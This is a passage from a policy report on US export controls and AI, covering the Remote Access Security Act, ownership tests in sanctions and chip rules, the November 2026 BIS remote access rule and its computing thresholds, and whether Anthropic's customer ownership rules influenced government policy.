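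### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would remove much of the doubt by adding "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The version that the House passed defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under American export jurisdiction "from a location other than where the item is physically located". The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

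Chips in a data centre fit this definition easily. Access to Claude would fit too if the model or its weights count as an item under the statute. The definition would therefore remove most of the argument over "release" but only part of the argument over "technology". It doesn't require access to cross a border. A German engineer who uses a model on a server in Virginia is in a different place from the item whether she is in San Francisco or Berlin.

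The bill covers negligent as well as deliberate access, which would give sellers a strong reason to find out who their users are. It doesn't change the standard for criminal liability. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules and their economic effects, but wouldn't need the committees' approval.

Applying export law to model access would not by itself create an ownership test. According to *Harvard Law Review*, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) currently define a foreign person as someone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. A Delaware company owned by a Shenzhen group is therefore not a foreign person. To exclude it, Congress or the Commerce Department would have to add an ownership criterion to the rules.

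The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby's page on the bill. The bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to the page on another tracker, PolicySoup. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick went to the same committee in December 2025.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today, since the House would be unlikely to vote to grant a power the department already had. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about existing law, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is limited evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

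The department's remote access rule of November 2026 hasn't filled the gap, because it covers chips and not a model's answers.

### Why everyone lost access

Payment and network details don't show a user's citizenship. A business account may cover thousands of employees, and when a request comes through a customer's own product, the developer may know nothing about the person who typed it. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that it was impractical to switch off only some customers because many share the same cloud service.

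The order took effect at once, so Anthropic couldn't keep the models running while it collected documents. If it had kept serving a million users in the United States, 70,000 of them foreign persons, and a hurried check had caught 99% of those, the other 700 would still have had access. If each counted as one violation at the 2025 maximum of $374,474, the penalties could have reached about $262 million. The government would be unlikely to demand that much from a company that had tried to comply, but few lawyers would risk a company on that assumption.

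Anthropic was already applying an ownership test, and it hardly helped. The test and the letter sort people in different ways:

| User | Anthropic's ownership rule | Letter of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| German bank with no Chinese shareholders | Eligible | Licence needed |
| Canadian developer working from Canada for an American-owned company | Eligible | Licence needed |
| Chinese citizen with permanent US residence, at an American-owned company | Eligible | No licence needed |
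| US citizen at a California company that a Shenzhen group owns | Excluded | No licence needed |

A seller can't learn from shareholder records which of a customer's engineers are Canadian. In the last case the records are even misleading, because the ownership rule excludes a company that the letter did not exclude under its definition of a foreign person.

With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could probably have complied more narrowly. It could have reopened Fable to individuals who proved American citizenship or permanent residence, and let business customers certify which of their employees qualified. American employers already have to record whether a new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or otherwise authorized to work. Customers abroad would still have lost the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers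 and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

The June 26 exemptions were easier to apply because they covered whole organisations. Once the department had named an organisation, its foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too, so Anthropic no longer had to check anyone's nationality.

An order aimed at Chinese-owned companies would also apply by organisation, so Anthropic's experience would help it comply. Anthropic could start by closing the accounts that its own rule already excludes and keep the rest of the service running, although hidden owners and relayed accounts would remain a problem. OpenAI, which publishes only a location test, would first have to ask its business customers who owns them. If the order took effect as suddenly as the one in June, OpenAI might have to suspend all customers whose ownership it didn't know.

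## How ownership tests entered American export rules

A government order against Chinese-owned customers would have many American precedents. Federal agencies applied ownership tests to companies long before any AI developer did, first in sanctions and later in rules on chips and personal data.

| Date | Measure | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, tightened in 2014 | Treasury's 50% rule | At least 50% owned by sanctioned persons | In force |
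| November 2023 | Commerce rule on advanced chips | Headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent | In force |
| April 2025 | Justice Department rule on sensitive data | At least 50% owned by a country of concern or by other covered persons | In force |
| September 4, 2025 | Anthropic's terms | More than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, or subject to control from there | In force, revised in November 2026 |
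| September 29, 2025 | Affiliates Rule | At least 50% owned by listed firms | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| May 31, 2026 | BIS guidance on chips | Confirms the headquarters test | In force |
| November 19, 2026 | Remote access rule | Headquarters of the company using the computing power, or of its ultimate parent | In force, open for comment |

### The older tests

The Treasury publishes the names of people and companies under sanctions. Americans must freeze their property and stop dealing with them. Under guidance from 2008, the freeze also covers any company that a sanctioned person owns at least half of, even if the company isn't on a list. Since August 2014 the Treasury has added up the stakes of different sanctioned owners, so two sanctioned businessmen with 25% each are enough to trigger the freeze. Only ownership counts, so a sanctioned chairman with 10% of the shares doesn't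 bring his company under the rule, although the Treasury advises caution in dealing with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first controlled chip exports mainly by destination. A Shenzhen group that couldn't import advanced chips could have them delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by introducing the headquarters test. Anthropic closed the same gap in its own terms of service almost two years later.

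The status of the headquarters test then became unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for advanced chips worldwide, which left little need for a special rule on Chinese subsidiaries. When the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could no longer be sure which older requirements still applied. Morrison Foerster describe "a lack of clarity" from then on. BIS answered the question for subsidiaries in its guidance of May 31, 2026, a year after the announcement.

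The test can also treat a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary more strictly than the company itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China but kept the presumption of denial for companies outside China whose parent is headquartered there. On paper, the Shenzhen group therefore had a better chance of getting H200s delivered to its head office than to its Singapore subsidiary. BIS may have thought a purchase through a third country looks more like an attempt to get around the rules.

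The government test closest to Anthropic's comes from the Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024). It restricts transfers of certain data to "covered persons", which include companies organised in China and foreign companies in which they own at least half, directly or indirectly. Unlike the Treasury's rule, this test doesn't depend on a list of names, so having a Chinese parent is enough for the Singapore subsidiary to be covered. But the test generally doesn't cover companies organised in the United States, whereas Anthropic excludes them as customers if they have the same parent.

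### Owned by a listed firm

The Affiliates Rule applies the Treasury's method to a different list, BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American items. Before September 29, 2025, a company didn't come under those restrictions just because a listed firm owned it. The rule would have applied them automatically to any company in which listed firms, alone or together, own at least 50%.

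Most Chinese-owned companies have no listed owner, so the rule would not have affected them. A Singapore software firm wholly owned by an unlisted Shenzhen games group would need no new licences, but if a listed telecoms manufacturer owned 60% of it, the firm would face the same restrictions as the manufacturer. The rule would also cover a Dubai trading house owned by a listed Russian company. Anthropic's ownership test excludes the subsidiary in all three cases.

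The Affiliates Rule also specifies how to treat ownership through chains of companies, which Anthropic's 2025 announcement did not. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), an owner counts even if it is unlisted and restricted only because of who owns it. For example, if a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, the rule covers the holding company, so its whole stake in a software firm counts. If the listed company owned only 45%, none of that stake would count.

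Even in full force, the Affiliates Rule probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from selling API access to a listed firm's subsidiary. The rule widened the set of companies that need a licence to receive exports, but it didn't change what counts as an export. Under BIS's advisory opinions, using a hosted program is not an export.

BIS estimated that suspending the rule would save exporters 245 licence applications in one year. That number is a poor measure of how much trade the rule affected, because an exporter who expects a refusal may drop the customer without applying.

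### Suspended for a trade deal

A trade deal with China led BIS to suspend the Affiliates Rule in November 2025. Under the same deal, China suspended the controls it had announced in October on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. Those controls also had a 50% clause, which covered subsidiaries of companies on China's control lists.

In its notice, BIS didn't mention the deal or China and wrote only that it would keep evaluating American national security and foreign policy interests. The notice set the Affiliates Rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. The day before, BIS published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends the suspension to January 10, 2027 and gives no reason. BIS doesn't seem to have announced anything further by early December.

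An ownership rule suits this kind of bargaining well. The government can offer relief to a whole class of companies by changing one date, which is much easier to defend than removing a missile-parts supplier from the Entity List. It can also threaten to restore the rule, since the text is already written, and a two-month extension makes that threat more immediate than another full year would have. Some of the burden falls on exporters, who have to keep track of their customers' owners in case the rule returns.

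But Washington didn't treat every control on China as negotiable. Ten days after extending the suspension, it brought into force the remote access rule, which targets Chinese AI developers much more directly. Washington could still offer to relax that rule in negotiations. BIS reviews licence applications under it case by case, so it could ease the restrictions by approving more of them, without suspending the rule.

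The government could suspend a legal ban on selling model access to Chinese-owned firms, as it did the Affiliates Rule. If the suspension lasted two months, OpenAI would have to decide whether to take back customers it might soon have to refuse again. Many of those customers would probably hesitate to return.

### Who needs a licence to rent out chips

The remote access rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is the first of these measures to apply a headquarters test to companies that only rent chips.

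A server maker now needs a licence to sell 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre in Japan if it knows that the operator has promised 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shenzhen. The licence requirement depends on where the company using the computing power, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed nations, but the rule covers data centres "wherever located".

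If the operator bought the chips for Japanese customers and signed up the Shenzhen developer a year later, it would need a licence, because the new use counts as an in-country transfer although the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this licence requirement applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale.

Operators that served such customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Losing its chip supply could hurt a data centre more than a fine if it has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

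The exporter's duty depends on "knowledge", which the export regulations define broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so the server maker can't protect itself by not asking who the operator's customers are.

BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even in part or through other companies. A Singapore start-up with a 45% Chinese shareholder wouldn't normally trigger the licence requirement, because it has its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese parent, but a data centre serving it should still find out about the shareholder. Some sellers of computing power now have to ask much the same questions about ownership as Anthropic does about buyers of Claude.

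BIS exempts one large use of rented chips, commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos to show each user. BIS thinks these don't pose the same threat to national security, so a Chinese shopping platform can keep using rented American chips to suggest products abroad. Chhabra, by contrast, argued that American models shouldn't help Chinese platforms win customers around the world. The exemption covers chips, not models, but it suggests that the government is less worried than Anthropic about a Chinese company's commercial success.

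### How much computing power is significant

A licence is necessary only above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip, TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

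The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 380 chips with twice the performance, since each of those counts double.

This is a low limit for training a frontier model. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the old control on model weights. That many H100s also have less than 1% of the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* reports that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed each buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, which it classed as a low amount of computing power. That older limit applied to yearly purchases, while the new one applies to computing power that data centres supply to companies from particular countries.

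A company could try to stay under the limit by renting 500 chips in one data centre and 400 in another. BIS counts both sets together if the sites are "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The 900 chips would then total about 14.2 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence.

If the two sites really are separate, the company stays under the limit. But it can't easily use them to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. Running a finished model is easier to split, since each site can hold a copy and answer its own users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more effectively than the sale of answers from Chinese models.

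How to count several Chinese customers in one data centre is less clear. If two unrelated Shenzhen companies each rent 400 H100s, neither exceeds the limit, but together they do. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power key issues for industry to raise in comments, due by January 19, 2027. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating computing power for Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

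Operators can't avoid the rule by building American chips into foreign-made servers. Export law normally ignores small amounts of American content in a foreign product, but this exception doesn't apply when someone in the supply chain knows the chips are for a restricted use.

### Does selling answers count as supplying computing power?

The remote access rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. Read literally, that could include OpenAI running GPT on advanced chips in an Irish data centre to answer prompts from a Shenzhen-owned firm in Singapore. BIS writes that it wants to prevent the use of these chips for running advanced models as well as training them.

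The narrower reading is probably right. Customers who rent chips decide what to run on them, whereas GPT's customers can only query a model that OpenAI chose and controls. BIS's introduction discusses data centres and connected cloud computing, but not the sale of a model's answers. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), from the think tank CSIS, also presents the rule as a restriction on China's access to advanced computing power.

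Law firms don't seem to have taken opposing positions on API sales so far. The closest published view is in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, where Wiley Rein writes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's older position on remote use but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. That reading leaves room to argue that a hosted model is still outside export law, but it doesn't settle the question.

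Even on the broad reading, many sales would fall outside the rule. If OpenAI buys chips in the United States and serves the Singapore firm from servers in Virginia, it hasn't exported any chips. The threshold would also be hard to apply to a service in which thousands of customers share the same machines, because total processing performance (TPP) measures what a chip can do, not how much each customer uses it.

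A large developer with servers abroad might still reach the limit. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $20 million. If half of what customers pay for a model's answers goes to chips, Chinese-owned customers would have to spend about $40 million a year at one data centre, or a linked group of centres, to use that much computing power. Anthropic estimated that the customers it gave up in 2025 were worth more than that in total.

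The difference matters most to OpenAI, because it has no published ownership test. If BIS adopted the broad reading, OpenAI would have to find out where its business customers' parent companies are headquartered, at least for customers it serves from abroad. A chip rule would then partly serve as a law on model access. Before the comment period ends, OpenAI could ask BIS to rule this out.

### The industry's first reactions

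Buyers and lenders reacted within days. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises a chip research firm's report. Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI rates the story as credible but unconfirmed.

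The remote access test may not be the main cause of these losses. The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent. A Malaysian data centre now has to wait for a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. Cancelled orders in Southeast Asia are therefore weak evidence of the losses that a test confined to Chinese-headquartered users would cause.

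SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. That would fit the threshold because running a model is easier than training one to split across small, separate sites. The firm estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, enough for about eight training clusters that draw 180 megawatts each. If that estimate is right, diverted chips may have helped Chinese developers at least as much as rented ones, which would explain why BIS dealt with both in one rule.

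Lawyers have objected to what BIS wrote about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable", and Wiley Rein says export controls did not bar data centres from providing this kind of remote access before November 2026. Operators that relied on BIS's earlier advice will want to know whether BIS now thinks they broke the law.

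How the government produced the rule also surprised specialists. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule "that was not written by BIS".

### Did company rules influence the government?

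Anthropic can't have given the Treasury or BIS the idea for these tests. By September 2025, the Treasury had used a 50% test for 17 years, and BIS had asked about chip buyers' headquarters for almost two years. Anthropic more likely borrowed from the government, since its 2025 wording combines a 50% threshold with a test of where the owner has its headquarters. But 50% is also the obvious place to draw a line, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

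The Affiliates Rule is the government rule most likely to have been influenced by Anthropic's policy, because it came only 25 days after Anthropic's announcement. However, 25 days is very little time to write a rule affecting exporters around the world, and the details match the Treasury's rule better than Anthropic's. Both government rules start at exactly 50% ownership and rely on lists of names, whereas Anthropic's example starts above 50% and covers companies based on their region.

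The remote access rule has more convincing explanations than Anthropic's example. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls" on chips, and the government was already concerned about rented computing power in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud customers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal could explain why the rule came out in November, but not why officials had been working on it for so long.

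The June 2026 directive is stronger evidence against direct copying. When the Commerce Department first restricted access to a frontier model, it used a nationality test rather than the ownership test that Anthropic was already applying to its customers. Anthropic had no way to apply the nationality test in time.

Anthropic did try to influence policy. Chhabra's December 2025 testimony, which called for a sector-wide restriction, is the closest thing on record to a request that the government adopt a rule like Anthropic's. A year later, neither Congress nor BIS had applied such a rule to model access. Anthropic's campaign for the chip bills may have had some effect, but that would not mean the chip controls were modeled on Anthropic's rule.

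No rulemaking text or lobbying record seems to cite a developer's exclusion of Chinese-owned customers as a reason for a government rule. Neither BIS's introduction to the remote access rule nor its two notices suspending the Affiliates Rule does so. If officials had relied on Anthropic's experience to show that ownership checks are practical, they would probably have said so when they imposed similar checks on data centres.

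But that silence is only moderate evidence, because export rules leave little public record. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposal or consider comments before a rule takes effect, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule twice without considering the comments it had received. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, but rarely its arguments. An official could have learned from Anthropic in a meeting without the rule showing it.

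The comments on the remote access rule may provide better evidence. If Anthropic or a cloud company describes its ownership checks in a comment, and BIS cites them when it revises the rule, that would document company practice influencing export regulation. BIS could also adopt a detail that appears in Anthropic's terms but in none of the older government tests, such as excluding customers of any size solely because they are controlled from an unsupported region.
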